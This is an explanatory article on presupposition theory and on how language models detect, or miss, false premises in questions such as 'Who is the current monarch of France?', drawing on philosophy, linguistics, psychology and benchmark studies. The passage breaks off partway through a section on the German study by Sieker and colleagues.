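# How language models should handle questions with anachronistic or category-error premises

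## Questions that take something false for granted

A false-premise question is a question that takes for granted something untrue. People mostly ask such questions in good faith, because a subject is new to them or they half-remember it. Someone who knows the subject will usually notice the mistake and point it out. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may answer as if nothing were wrong. Some of these questions place an institution or office at a time when it did not exist. Others ask of a thing something that cannot apply to it. Four examples cover the main cases:

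- (a) What did the UN Security Council decide about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931?
- (b) Who is the current monarch of France?
- (c) What is the boiling point of the Treaty of Versailles?
- (d) Who was Prime Minister of Great Britain in 1700?

Question (a) asks about a real event but names a body that did not yet exist. Japan did invade Manchuria, after an explosion on a railway near Mukden on 18 September 1931. The UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 1st year* (1946) begin with a meeting in London on 17 January 1946, more than fourteen years later. The crisis went to the League of Nations. *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, recounts that a League commission investigated and declined to recognise Manchukuo, the state that Japan had declared in the region. When the League ratified the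 report in 1933, the Japanese delegation walked out. Whoever asks (a) therefore has the crisis, the year and the kind of institution right, but names the wrong institution.

The timing is reversed in (b), since France had monarchs for centuries but has none now. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021), a study of questions that search systems cannot answer, pairs (b) with the same question about the United Kingdom, which does have an answer. The two questions differ only in the country name, so their grammar doesn't show that the French one has a false premise.

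Question (c) would be wrong at any date, because a treaty is an agreement between states, not a substance that can boil. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test for models that answer from supplied documents, includes a similar question, "What color is sadness?" Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) give another in *MultiHoax*: "How many eyes does the sun have?" They note that people easily see through such questions, and they designed their own dataset around false premises that a non-expert would miss.

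The premise of (d) is false partly because Great Britain did not exist in 1700. England and Scotland were separate kingdoms until 1 May 1707. The office of prime minister is harder to date because nobody founded it. Historians generally count Robert Walpole, who came to power in 1721, as the first prime minister. The title was in informal use by the 1730s and became official only in 1905. Whichever date is used, the premise is false for 1700. For 1725, "Robert Walpole" is the normal answer, although a purist could object that the office did not exist in law.

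### Terms for questions and replies

A *presupposition*, or premise, is something a question takes for granted. Question (a) has at least three: that a UN Security Council existed in 1931, that Japan invaded Manchuria that year, and that the Council decided something about it. Only the second is true. A *false-premise question* has at least one false presupposition. A question whose presuppositions are all true is *sound*, such as "What did the League of Nations do about Japan's invasion of Manchuria?" An *anachronistic premise* places a thing at a time when it did not exist, as in (a), (b) and (d). A *category error* gives a thing a property or relation that things of its kind cannot have, as in (c).

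A *challenge* is a reply that calls the premise false or doubtful, such as "The Security Council did not exist in 1931; the League of Nations handled the crisis." A *false challenge* does the same to a true premise, for example by telling a user that Japan never invaded Manchuria. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, grade each on a scale from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it ignores or repeats the false claim and 5 if it identifies the claim and explains the mistake. On a question with no false premise, a reply scores 1 if it alleges one and 5 if it simply answers. Replies that express doubt without saying whether the premise is false score in the middle of both scales.

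*Abstention* is a wider term. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use it for any reply that refrains from answering directly, whether by pleading ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. Their *AbstentionBench* is a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models withhold answers when they should. Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as an abstention in reply to (a). It is better than an invented resolution, but it leaves the user believing that the Security Council was sitting in 1931, so a model could score well on abstention while leaving many users with that belief.

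### Unverifiable, ambiguous and hypothetical questions

Other kinds of question also lack a straightforward answer, and the reply that suits a false premise does not suit them.

A premise is unverifiable when the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. Kim and colleagues checked premises against only the one Wikipedia page linked to each question, so their "unverifiable" label covers two different situations. One user asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy. Mars is not publicly traded and has no stock symbol, so that premise is false. Another asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. A careful system can say only that it could not confirm that anyone sells them, and someone may well do so. A model that treats missing evidence as disproof will wrongly challenge some true premises, especially those about obscure people and small institutions, for which evidence is most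 often missing. Question (a) does not require this caution because the date of the Council's first meeting is on record.

An ambiguous question leaves open what the user means or omits a detail the answer depends on, but it may contain nothing false. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who knows the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), which sorts hard-to-answer questions into types, includes "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" A useful reply asks for the missing detail or covers the likely readings. Question (a) would become ambiguous if it were shortened to "What did the Council decide about Manchuria?", because "the Council" could then mean the League's own Council, and on that reading the question assumes nothing false.

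Sometimes it is unclear whether the user holds the false belief. In *CREPE*, a dataset of questions from Reddit, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) discuss a user who wondered how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. The user may have thought that boards manage a company from day to day, but Yu and colleagues call this debatable.

Openly hypothetical questions depart from the facts on purpose. *Knowledge of Knowledge* classifies "Why is grass purple?" as a false assumption but "What would India be like if it hadn't been colonized by Britain?" as a counterfactual. The "if" shows that the user knows what happened. Kim and colleagues list this construction among the wordings that carry a presupposition, in this case that the "if" clause is untrue. "What would the Security Council have decided about Manchuria if it had existed in 1931?" therefore correctly presupposes that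 the Council did not exist then, and a reply explaining this would only repeat what the user had said.

Kirichenko and colleagues also distinguish between questions to which nobody knows the answer, questions of opinion, and "stale" questions, where events since the model's training may have changed the answer. The British version of (b) is now an example of a stale question, since "Elizabeth II" was the correct answer in 2021 but no longer is.

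### How a model comes to answer, and why the answer misleads

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows how this process can answer a question. If the model is given an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*, the likeliest continuation is her name. The model learns these probabilities by repeatedly predicting the next token in vast amounts of text, while a correction procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning or search the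 web before they reply.

The basic procedure has no separate step for checking a question's premises. A model challenges (a) only if its training has made a challenge a likely continuation, or if its reasoning or a search turns up the problem. But in ordinary text, a question about a Security Council decision is usually followed by an account of one, with a resolution number and a vote. Grading also pushes models toward answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that says "I don't know" when unsure.

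Reasoning before the reply helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that presupposed false claims with increasing strength, on a scale from 0 to 4. With reasoning off, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 74.7% at the weakest level to 36.5% at the strongest. With reasoning on, it fell from 80.0% to 55.2%.

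An invented answer to (a) is a different kind of error from an ordinary factual slip. In an example of an ordinary slip, Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The question was sound, since Kalai does have a birthday. The mistake was in the date itself, and a user could correct it by looking up the right one.

Question (a) has no right answer of the kind requested, and the worst error in a reply that supplies one is implied rather than stated. Kim and colleagues give two examples from search results in January 2021. For "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" Google returned Thomas Edison, and Bing gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium. They write that any name or year endorses the premise, because it implies that some linguist did invent the lightbulb or that Curie did discover uranium. In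 the same way, crediting any decision to the Security Council confirms the user's belief that the Council existed at the time.

Even careful users will have trouble catching a false premise that an answer accepts, because they normally check only what the answer asserts. Suppose a model describes the League of Nations' inquiry into Manchuria, its refusal to recognise Manchukuo and Japan's walkout, but attributes them all to the UN Security Council. A search would confirm that each event happened, leaving the user more confident but still wrong about which body was involved.

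Ignorance is also a less likely explanation for an error on (a) than for one on the birthday. A private person's birthday may appear in the training text once or not at all, whereas accounts of the founding of the United Nations are common. A model that invents a resolution for 1931 may well give the correct year if asked when the Council first met.

### How common such questions are

Published estimates of the share of questions that take something false for granted run from about 13% to about 25%. The low figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who labelled a small sample of questions that people had put to ChatGPT. The high figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things that puzzle them, so one would expect more misunderstandings there. The share is lower in heavily filtered search queries, and Yu and colleagues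 put it below 5% in one well-known collection. Wang and colleagues also cite 21% from Kim and colleagues, but that is a share of only the unanswerable search questions, and it counts premises that could not be confirmed from one document.

None of these figures separates anachronisms and category errors from other false premises, so they give no rate for questions like (a) or (c). Even at the high estimate, three in four questions are sound, so a model that challenged every question would usually be wrong.

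### From the question to the reply

The first step in handling such a question is to find what it takes for granted, and the second is to check it. The four examples fail at different points. An invented treaty or council would fail a check of whether it exists. The Security Council and the French monarchy are real and fail only on the date, while the prime minister of 1700 fails on the date and the country together. The Treaty of Versailles passes all of those checks and fails only on whether a treaty is the kind of thing that boils. The result of the check determines whether the reply should be an answer, a challenge, a request for detail or an admission of doubt.

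Developers need test questions with both true and false premises to measure how often a model misses a false premise and how often it objects to a true one. They can then try to change its behaviour through training or instructions. If the scores improve, they still have to check whether the model now detects false premises or has only learned the wordings that tend to accompany them.

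## Finding what a question takes for granted

Philosophers debated statements about the French monarch in question (b) long before question-answering systems existed. Their debate bears on what a good reply to (b) has to contain, and linguists later developed it into tests for finding presuppositions.

### The present King of France

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, asked how to interpret "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. The sentence has the same form as "the King of England is bald", which is about a particular man, but it isn't about anyone. Logic also seems to require that either the sentence or its denial be true, yet the king would appear neither on a list of all bald things nor on a list of everything else.

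Russell's solution was that "the present King of France" does not stand for anything by itself. A sentence of the form "the F is G" makes three claims together: there is an F, there is only one, and it is G. In modern symbols:

∃x (F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x))

"The King of France is bald" is false because part of what it claims is that there is a king, and there is none. "The King of France is not bald" is also false if it means that there is a king and he is not bald. But it is true if it means "it is false that there is a king who is bald", and this reading solves the logical problem.

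Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, objected that a speaker who calls the king of France wise takes the king's existence for granted rather than stating it. Cohen (2008), in a lecture handout titled *Strawson*, explains that Russell counts "the king of France is bald" as false if there is no king, while Strawson holds that the sentence is meaningful but that anyone who uses it today says nothing true or false. Cohen thinks the weak point of Strawson's theory is that it has to explain how a meaningful sentence can lack a truth value. Russell complained that Strawson had focused on the word "present" in "the present king of France", and that his argument would have failed if the example had said "in 1905" instead.

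Question (b) contains "current", so the truth of its premise depends on when someone asks it. The premise was true in 1780. Questions (a) and (d) contain dates, so their premises are false whenever anyone asks.

On Russell's account, "X is the current monarch of France" is false whoever X is, and "nobody is" is true. Strawson's account is about phrases that a speaker uses to refer to something, so it applies most directly to a variant of (b) such as "How old is the current monarch of France?" Strawson would call any age given in reply neither true nor false. On both accounts, no direct answer is true, and the right reply is that France has no monarch.

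Strawson's and Russell's accounts differ on a yes/no question such as "Is the current monarch of France bald?" Strawson would accept neither "yes" nor "no". Russell's analysis makes "no" true on one reading, but the user will probably take it to mean that France has a king with hair. A bare "no" is therefore a poor reply whichever account is right.

Strawson later softened his view. By 1964, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), he found it natural to call "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" false, because the sentence is about the exhibition. He still felt that the question of truth does not arise for "The king of France is bald", which is about the king. By this reasoning, "no" is a more acceptable answer to "Was the exhibition visited by the king of France?" than to "Is the king of France bald?"

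In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell called the whole disagreement "a mere question of verbal convenience". He preferred to define "false" so that every meaningful sentence is either true or false. To show that ordinary usage did not favour Strawson, he imagined a country where people cannot hold public office if they consider it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. Russell thought an atheist who used Strawson's argument to claim that he did not consider the statement false would seem "somewhat shifty".

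People who label data for question-answering systems face a similar choice. They can grade answers with just "true" and "false" if they follow Russell, but they need a third label if they follow Strawson. Kim and colleagues adopted Strawson's view that "the" presupposes that a thing exists and is unique in the context. They note that linguists still dispute this, and that on one rival analysis "the" does not presuppose existence.

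### Words and constructions that carry presuppositions

"The" is one of many *triggers*, words and constructions that carry a presupposition. Kim and colleagues chose their triggers by how often they occur in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each linked to a Wikipedia page. The examples below come from that collection.

| Trigger | Question | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
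| Question word | which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature | Some philosopher advocated it. |
| Question word | when was the jury system abolished in india | India abolished the jury system at some time. |
| Definite article | when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac | The Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat, and only one. |
| Factive verb | when was it discovered that the sun rotates | The sun rotates. |
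| Possessive | what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean | Ecuador has a flag. |
| Temporal clause | how old was macbeth when he died in the play | Macbeth died in the play. |

A question about the year of the cat in the Chinese zodiac has a false premise, because the Chinese zodiac has a rabbit where the Vietnamese one has a cat. Factive verbs, such as "discover", "know" and "prove", presuppose that the clause after them is true.

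The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a longer list, which includes verbs such as "stop". "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The list also includes words that apply only to certain kinds of thing, such as "bachelor", which presupposes an adult male. "Boiling point" in question (c) similarly presupposes a substance.

Some premises depend on small words that a short list will miss. Yu and colleagues describe someone asking whether a research paper's indexing method could create question-answering datasets in other domains besides Wikipedia. The word "other" presupposes that the method had already created one, but the method was not for creating them. Yu and colleagues note that finding such premises takes knowledge of the field.

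### The negation test

Negating a sentence shows what it presupposes rather than merely states, because the presuppositions are still implied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts," which implies that there is a knave, that somebody stole the tarts, and that the knave did something illegal. The negation, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts," still implies the first two, so they are presuppositions. It no longer implies that the knave did anything illegal, so that was an ordinary consequence of the original sentence.

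The negation test works only on statements, so a question must first be turned into one. Question (a) becomes "The UN Security Council decided something about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931", and its negation is "The UN Security Council decided nothing about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931." Both imply that the Council existed and that Question (a)'s invasion took place. Question (a) also takes for granted that the Council decided something, but the negation does not imply this. The negation test cannot find this premise because it comes from the question word "what". Replacing "what" with "something", "who" with "someone", or "when" with "at some time" reveals such premises.

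The logician Nuel Belnap proposed in 1966 that a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer, a definition that covers both sorts of premise. It leaves open whether "nothing" and "nobody" count as answers. "Nothing" is a normal reply to "What did the League decide on Tuesday?", and it gives the user no reason to doubt that the League exists. In reply to (a), "nothing" would leave the user's false belief about the Council in place, just as "I don't know" would.

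The test is also less reliable for some triggers than for others. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 passages of American English containing ten types of trigger. They reversed each trigger sentence, usually by adding "not", and had people rate how likely the supposed presupposition was to be true. The majority verdict was the same for both versions in 96.0% of cases for temporal clauses and 73.0% for change-of-state verbs. For verbs that introduce a clause, the figure was only 31.3%, but that group included "think" and "say" as well as "know", and reporting what another person thinks does not imply that it is true. A program that treats "believe" like "know" will extract premises that the user never held.

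### Why a premise survives in a question

Presuppositions also carry over into constructions other than negation, an effect linguists call *projection*. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and "Maybe it's the knave that stole the tarts" both imply that there is a knave. Question (b) can therefore have a false premise even though it asserts nothing.

There are several explanations for why a question carries the same premise as the matching statement. On Strawson's view, a sentence can be true or false only if its premise holds, so asking whether it is true makes sense only if the premise holds too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought we should study what speakers presuppose rather than what sentences presuppose. A speaker who uses a sentence normally expects the listener to share certain information, whether asserting or asking. A more recent proposal is that information projects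 when it is not the point under discussion. The user who asks (a) wants to know about a decision, not whether the Council exists, so the Council's existence projects.

Roberts and Simons (2023) argue in *Preconditions and Projection* that factive and change-of-state verbs have no presupposition built into them, and that projection is predictable largely from the verbs' detailed meanings. Stopping something, for instance, requires having done it before. If they are right, a list of trigger words is only a rough guide to what a speaker takes for granted, because context also affects it.

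Sometimes the surrounding construction cancels a presupposition. In 1973 the linguist Lauri Karttunen sorted constructions into three groups by their effect on presuppositions. *Holes*, such as "perhaps", let presuppositions through. *Plugs*, such as "told", block them, so "Mary told Jim that the King of France was bald" does not commit the speaker to there being a King of France. *Filters*, such as "if", block some and let others through. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" presupposes that there were tarts, but not that there is a knave, because the first half explicitly raises the possibility of a knave.

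A question can mention a French king or monarch without assuming that France has one. "Who do French royalists say is the rightful king?" can have a true answer although France has no king. "If France still has a monarch, who is it?" leaves open whether France has one. A system that treated "France has a king" as a premise of either question would challenge a sound question.

Because conditionals vary, *Let's CONFER* (2025) provides a dataset for testing language models on them. It contains five types of "if" sentence, which also appear under negation, in questions and after "Sam believes that".

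Emphasis, which typed questions rarely show, can also affect what a sentence takes for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher warns a student about what will follow if the teaching assistant "discovers that your work is plagiarized". The teacher seems to take the plagiarism for granted if the stress is on "discovers", but this is much less clear if the stress is on "plagiarized".

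### Extracting the premises of (a) and (d) by hand

Replacing the question word and then applying the negation test gives the main premises of (a) and (d). The table sorts these premises by what someone would have to check.

| | (a) What did the UN Security Council decide about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931? | (d) Who was Prime Minister of Great Britain in 1700? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a UN Security Council: true. Japan carried out an invasion: true. | There has been an office of Prime Minister of Great Britain: true. |
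| Time | The invasion was in 1931: true. The Council existed in 1931: false. | The office existed in 1700: false. |
| Place | The invasion was in Manchuria: true. | There was a state called Great Britain in 1700: false. |
| Role | The Council decided something about the invasion: false. | Someone held the office in 1700, and only one person did: false. |

The premises depend on one another. The Council made no decision in 1931 because it did not exist. In (d), nobody held the office because neither the office nor its country existed.

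Question (a) also has a second reading. "In 1931" could modify only the invasion, so the question could be about a decision at any later date. On that reading, the user presupposes only that the Council considered the invasion at some point, which could have been in 1946 or after. Most people would take the question to be about a response at the time, but an extractor must choose a reading before it can write down the premise about time.

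Question (d) could mislead a checker in a different way, because "Great Britain" is also the name of an island, which existed in 1700. A checker that looked up the name without recognizing that it must refer to a state here would accept the premise. "Prime Minister" also has no "the" in front of it, so a program that searched for definite articles would find nothing.

### The first automatic pipeline

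Kim and colleagues automated this kind of analysis in 2021. Their pipeline generates a question's presuppositions, checks each one against a source, and explains any that fail. Later systems have largely kept this design.

Kim and colleagues first looked at how often identifying a question's presuppositions might help. Two of them read 100 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions that began with words such as "who" or "when" and that annotators had found unanswerable. Both agreed that an unverifiable presupposition explained why 30 of the questions were unanswerable. Question words triggered 19 of those presuppositions, "the" triggered 10, and a factive verb triggered one. Such questions make up about 69% of the collection, which led to an overall estimate of 21%. Other causes included unclear references, as in "what kind of vw jetta do i have", and links to the wrong Wikipedia page.

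**Generating presuppositions.** A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, divides the question into phrases. Rules for each trigger then rearrange the phrases to fit a template. For "who", the template begins "there is someone that", and for "the" it adds "exists" and "is contextually unique" to the noun phrase. One of the researchers examined 162 presuppositions generated from 53 questions and judged 134 of them (82.7%) to be valid. Of the rest, 18 were ungrammatical and 10 were grammatical but not presuppositions of the question.

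The rules fail in that last way because they ignore meaning. The possessive rule turns "Ecuador's flag" into "Ecuador has flag", which is right apart from the grammar, but it also turns "Bachelor's degree" into "Bachelor has degree". Projection also causes errors, as when the program takes "who does pip believe is estella's mother" and extracts the premise that Estella has a mother, although the question is about what Pip believes.

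These rules can also fail to isolate a false premise. Question (d) would produce one line, "there is someone that was prime minister of great britain in 1700", which combines every false premise in the table. Question (a) would produce "'un security council' exists", which is true today. Only the line for "what" would connect the Council to 1931, and if that line failed the check, the program could not tell whether the Council had decided nothing or had not existed.

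Kim and colleagues labelled 462 presuppositions by whether the linked Wikipedia page supported them. They first corrected the generated wording by hand so that mistakes from the first step would not affect the results. The main method for checking them was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a given statement follows from it. The articles were too long for these models, so the program compared the presupposition with one sentence at a time and accepted it if any sentence supported it.

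The best version had extra training on nearly 16,000 pairs of presuppositions and Wikipedia sentences. It also extracted presuppositions from the article, to make them easier to compare with the question's. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for giving every presupposition the more common label. Accuracy understates the improvement, because a system that always gives the more common label never correctly identifies cases with the other label. On macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight, the best version reached 0.60, against 0.44 for always giving the more common label.

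To explain why a question can't be answered, the program puts "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" before the failed presupposition. For a search about the release date of *Back to the Future Part 4*, that presupposition is that there is some point in time at which the film comes out. Kim and colleagues suggest that a more fluent system would say it could not verify that the film will ever come out. Raters preferred explanations of this type, polished by hand, to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable.

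Kim and colleagues also gave the presuppositions and the results of the checks to an existing question-answering model. Its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%, which they attribute to unreliable checks. The original model had answered "who played david brent's girlfriend in the office" with Julia Davis, an actress who had voiced a different character. With the added information, it correctly treated the question as unanswerable. But when a user asked what the underwater volcano Lōihi was and where it originated, the checker failed to confirm that the volcano originated anywhere, and the model no longer gave its correct answer.

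### Extraction with language models

Developers now usually give a language model an instruction and a few worked examples instead of using the parser and templates. *PreWoMe* (2023), a system for questions that need long answers, uses the ungrammatical question "When did the great depression began before world war 1?" as an example. The prompt lists three presuppositions for it: there was a Great Depression, there was a First World War, and the Depression began before the war. Only the last is false. The list separates whether the events happened from when they happened, which the 2021 templates could not do for (a).

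Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the instruction. In the first, the model lists the question's presuppositions directly, including implicit ones. In the second, taken from earlier work, the model rewrites the question as a statement without answering it, then lists the statement's separate assumptions as complete sentences while considering what the user wants to know. For (d), the statement would be something like "Someone was Prime Minister of Great Britain in 1700", which is also where the analysis by hand starts.

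A language model doesn't need a rule for each trigger, so it can in principle recognize that "Bachelor's degree" is not an ordinary possessive or that "other" carries a premise. But someone still has to decide which premises are worth listing. Wang and colleagues tell the model in both of their instructions that there will always be at least one. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), which uses a model to label features of questions, counts only "nontrivial" presuppositions. Its examples mark "Who is the king of France now?" as having such a presupposition, but not "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?", which assumes only that the book exists. The 2021 templates would have extracted a premise from both questions.

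A longer list of premises is more likely to include the false one, but it also gives the checker more chances to reject a true one, which Wang and colleagues found current checkers often do. A checker that wrongly rejected one true premise in twenty, independently each time, would object to 5% of sound questions if it checked one premise per question and to about 26% if it checked six.

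## Why people and models go along with a false premise

Listeners accept most presuppositions without checking them, and conversation would be very slow if they didn't. Philosophers of language have a fairly exact account of this habit, which explains why going along with a premise is often right and why doing so fails on question (a).

### Common ground and accommodation

The *common ground* of a conversation is the information that the participants treat as shared. The idea is chiefly Stalnaker's. People can treat a claim as shared without believing it. They may accept it for the sake of argument, for example, or a guest who privately doubts a host's story may let it stand.

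One way to represent the common ground is by the possibilities it leaves open. Suppose a colleague says "My sister is coming to lunch tomorrow" to someone who knows nothing about the colleague's family. Beforehand, three possibilities are open:

- The colleague has no sister.
- The colleague has a sister, who is coming to lunch.
- The colleague has a sister, who is not coming to lunch.

The listener first rules out the possibility that the colleague has no sister, because the sentence makes no sense without one, and then accepts the assertion that she is coming. The first step is *accommodation*, the acceptance of a presupposition that was not yet shared. Von Fintel (2008), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes it as adjusting the context "quietly and without fuss". If the colleague had asked "Is my sister coming to lunch tomorrow?", the listener would still have accepted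 that the colleague had a sister, but whether she was coming would have stayed open until somebody answered.

The sentence about the sister began as an objection to the idea of common ground. Von Fintel (2000), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, traces it to the linguist Burton-Roberts, who pointed out in 1989 that people who mention a sister don't necessarily assume the listener already knew about her. If a presupposition had to be shared in advance, the sentence should sound wrong, but it sounds normal. Another critic, Gauker, concluded in 1998 that the common-ground theory could not be maintained. Most supporters of the theory think it needs an additional account of how a premise can become shared during the conversation.

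Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, gave a rule for this. If a remark requires a presupposition that nobody was making a moment earlier, then, other things being equal and within limits, the conversation takes on that presupposition when the remark is made. Lewis described this as the conversation's "score" tending to change to make a remark acceptable. In baseball, by contrast, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count doesn't change to four to make the walk correct. The rule explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, because the first half has already established that Fred has children.

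Lewis added the condition "provided that nobody objects". A listener could object by saying "But France has three kings!" and keep the premise from being accepted. A model that answers (a) without objecting lets the premise enter the common ground.

Accommodation is also harder when the premise conflicts with what the listener already accepts. Someone who knows that the United Nations was founded in 1945 has already ruled out every possibility in which its Security Council met in 1931. Dropping the possibilities that conflict with the premise would leave none, so the listener must either object or give up a belief. *Philosophy of Language*, an MIT lecture handout, notes this limit on Lewis's rule, because people may add an assumption that a remark requires, but it is doubtful that they would abandon a prior belief for it.

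The colleague's mention of a sister tells the listener something new, and the colleague is the best available authority on whether she exists. A model is in the same position when a user asks what to cook for a vegetarian sister. It has no reason to doubt that she exists, and asking for evidence would be absurd. But with (a), the model is probably better informed than the user.

### When listeners object

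Linguists use the reply "Hey, wait a minute" as another test for presuppositions. If someone says that Mary has stopped smoking, a listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Mary used to smoke." It would be odd to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Mary had stopped," because that is what the speaker was telling them. Linguists can apply this test to a question without first turning it into a statement. "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that France had a monarch" is a natural response to (b).

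The test identifies what a listener could object to, but it doesn't predict when they will. Listeners have a reason to let minor things pass, because an objection interrupts the conversation and changes the subject to something nobody had raised. Plausibility also matters. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, give the example of a listener who doesn't know what pets the speaker has. The listener will probably accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" but may not accept "I have to take my penguin to the vet".

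Psychologists call this selective trust *epistemic vigilance*. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that people have evolved mechanisms for deciding how far to believe what others tell them. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) summarises their account as saying that people assess both how reliable the source is and how plausible the content is.

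There can be too much vigilance as well as too little. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) recommends scrutinising a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. It describes a quick appraisal that determines whether a slower evaluation follows. If so, a premise that seems right at first glance never gets a closer look. Question (c) should fail the quick appraisal, because treaties obviously can't boil. Question (a) could easily pass it, because responding to invasions is part of the Security Council's job.

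### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take ...", most people say two, although most of them know the biblical story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*, which Erickson and Mattson documented in 1981.

In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, participants answered general-knowledge questions, four of which contained a wrong word. The researchers had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants who later showed they knew the relevant facts had still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to mark true or false, the average fell to 26.5%. An article in The Conversation says 80% of participants in the original study missed the error, but that figure appears to refer to the Moses question alone.

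The illusion depends on how closely the wrong word resembles the right one. Replacing Noah with Nixon eliminated it. In a 1990 Dutch study, the illusion rate was 29% with closely related names and 16% with less closely related ones, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments.

People are also more likely to miss an error when the sentence emphasizes something else, as one would expect if listeners pay less attention to whatever is not the point of a sentence. Brédart and Modolo tested this in French in 1988. Only 9.2% of responses missed the error in sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", compared with 34.1% for "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". A follow-up that used underlined capitals for emphasis instead of grammar found a similar difference.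 But Büttner also reports experiments from 1996 suggesting that capitals work at least partly by making people more willing to object in general, rather than better at telling sound questions from faulty ones.

#### Politeness, ignorance and effort

A 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit suggests that people don't simply notice the mistake and answer anyway out of politeness. Some participants were told to overlook wrong words, and others to take every question literally. Those told to overlook wrong words were faster and made fewer mistakes. If people normally noticed errors and then chose to overlook them, that instruction should have been the harder one to follow, because it adds a step.

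In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave people an easy way to object to a false premise. Each of their 40 multiple-choice questions included "can't say" as an option, and half of the questions contained a wrong word. For 49% of these faulty questions, participants still chose the answer that would have been right if the word had been correct. In a second experiment, the option read "This question can't be answered in this form", and a test at the end checked whether participants knew the correct word. Excluding the questions where they didn't know it lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%.

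Lack of effort doesn't fully explain the illusion either. In a third experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. These participants still fell for 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% for participants with no money at stake.

These experiments also recorded objections to sound questions. In the first, participants chose "can't say" for about 11% of them, though some may have meant only that they didn't know the answer. The figure was only about 2% in the second, where the option was worded more explicitly, but the participants were also American online workers instead of German students. When a model says it "can't answer" a question, the user likewise can't tell whether it is objecting to the premise or lacks the information.

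A common explanation is *partial matching*, in which people compare a question with what they remember and, if enough of it fits, answer without checking the rest. An ark, animals and a biblical patriarch are enough to remind people of the story of Noah. In question (a), likewise, everything fits what happened except the name of the organisation. People who know the dates of both organisations might therefore still miss the error, though none of these experiments used that question.

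Even so, people who miss the error may partly register it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, made participants give a first answer under time pressure while doing a second task, then let them think for as long as they liked. One question asked which country Margaret Thatcher was president of, although she was a prime minister. Participants who went along with an error were less confident in their answers than they were on sound questions, even in the hurried first stage. Some of those who caught the error did so at once, so catching it does not always require slow deliberation.

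Making people more careful can also reduce correct answers. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that when Song and Schwarz printed some questions in a hard-to-read font, participants gave fewer wrong answers to the Moses question but also fewer correct answers to a sound question. Participants trusted their first thought less on both questions, even though it was right on the second.

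### Plausible premises and language models

Sieker and colleagues tested whether the sentence features that affect people's acceptance of presuppositions also affect language models. They wrote 1,104 yes/no questions in German, each presupposing that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. In one, they asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when Janine Wissler, of the left-wing party Die Linke, stopped her magic show at a conference of the right-wing AfD. Three models each answered every question three times. Human annotators then judged whether each reply rejected the premise, accepted it, or left the matter unclear.

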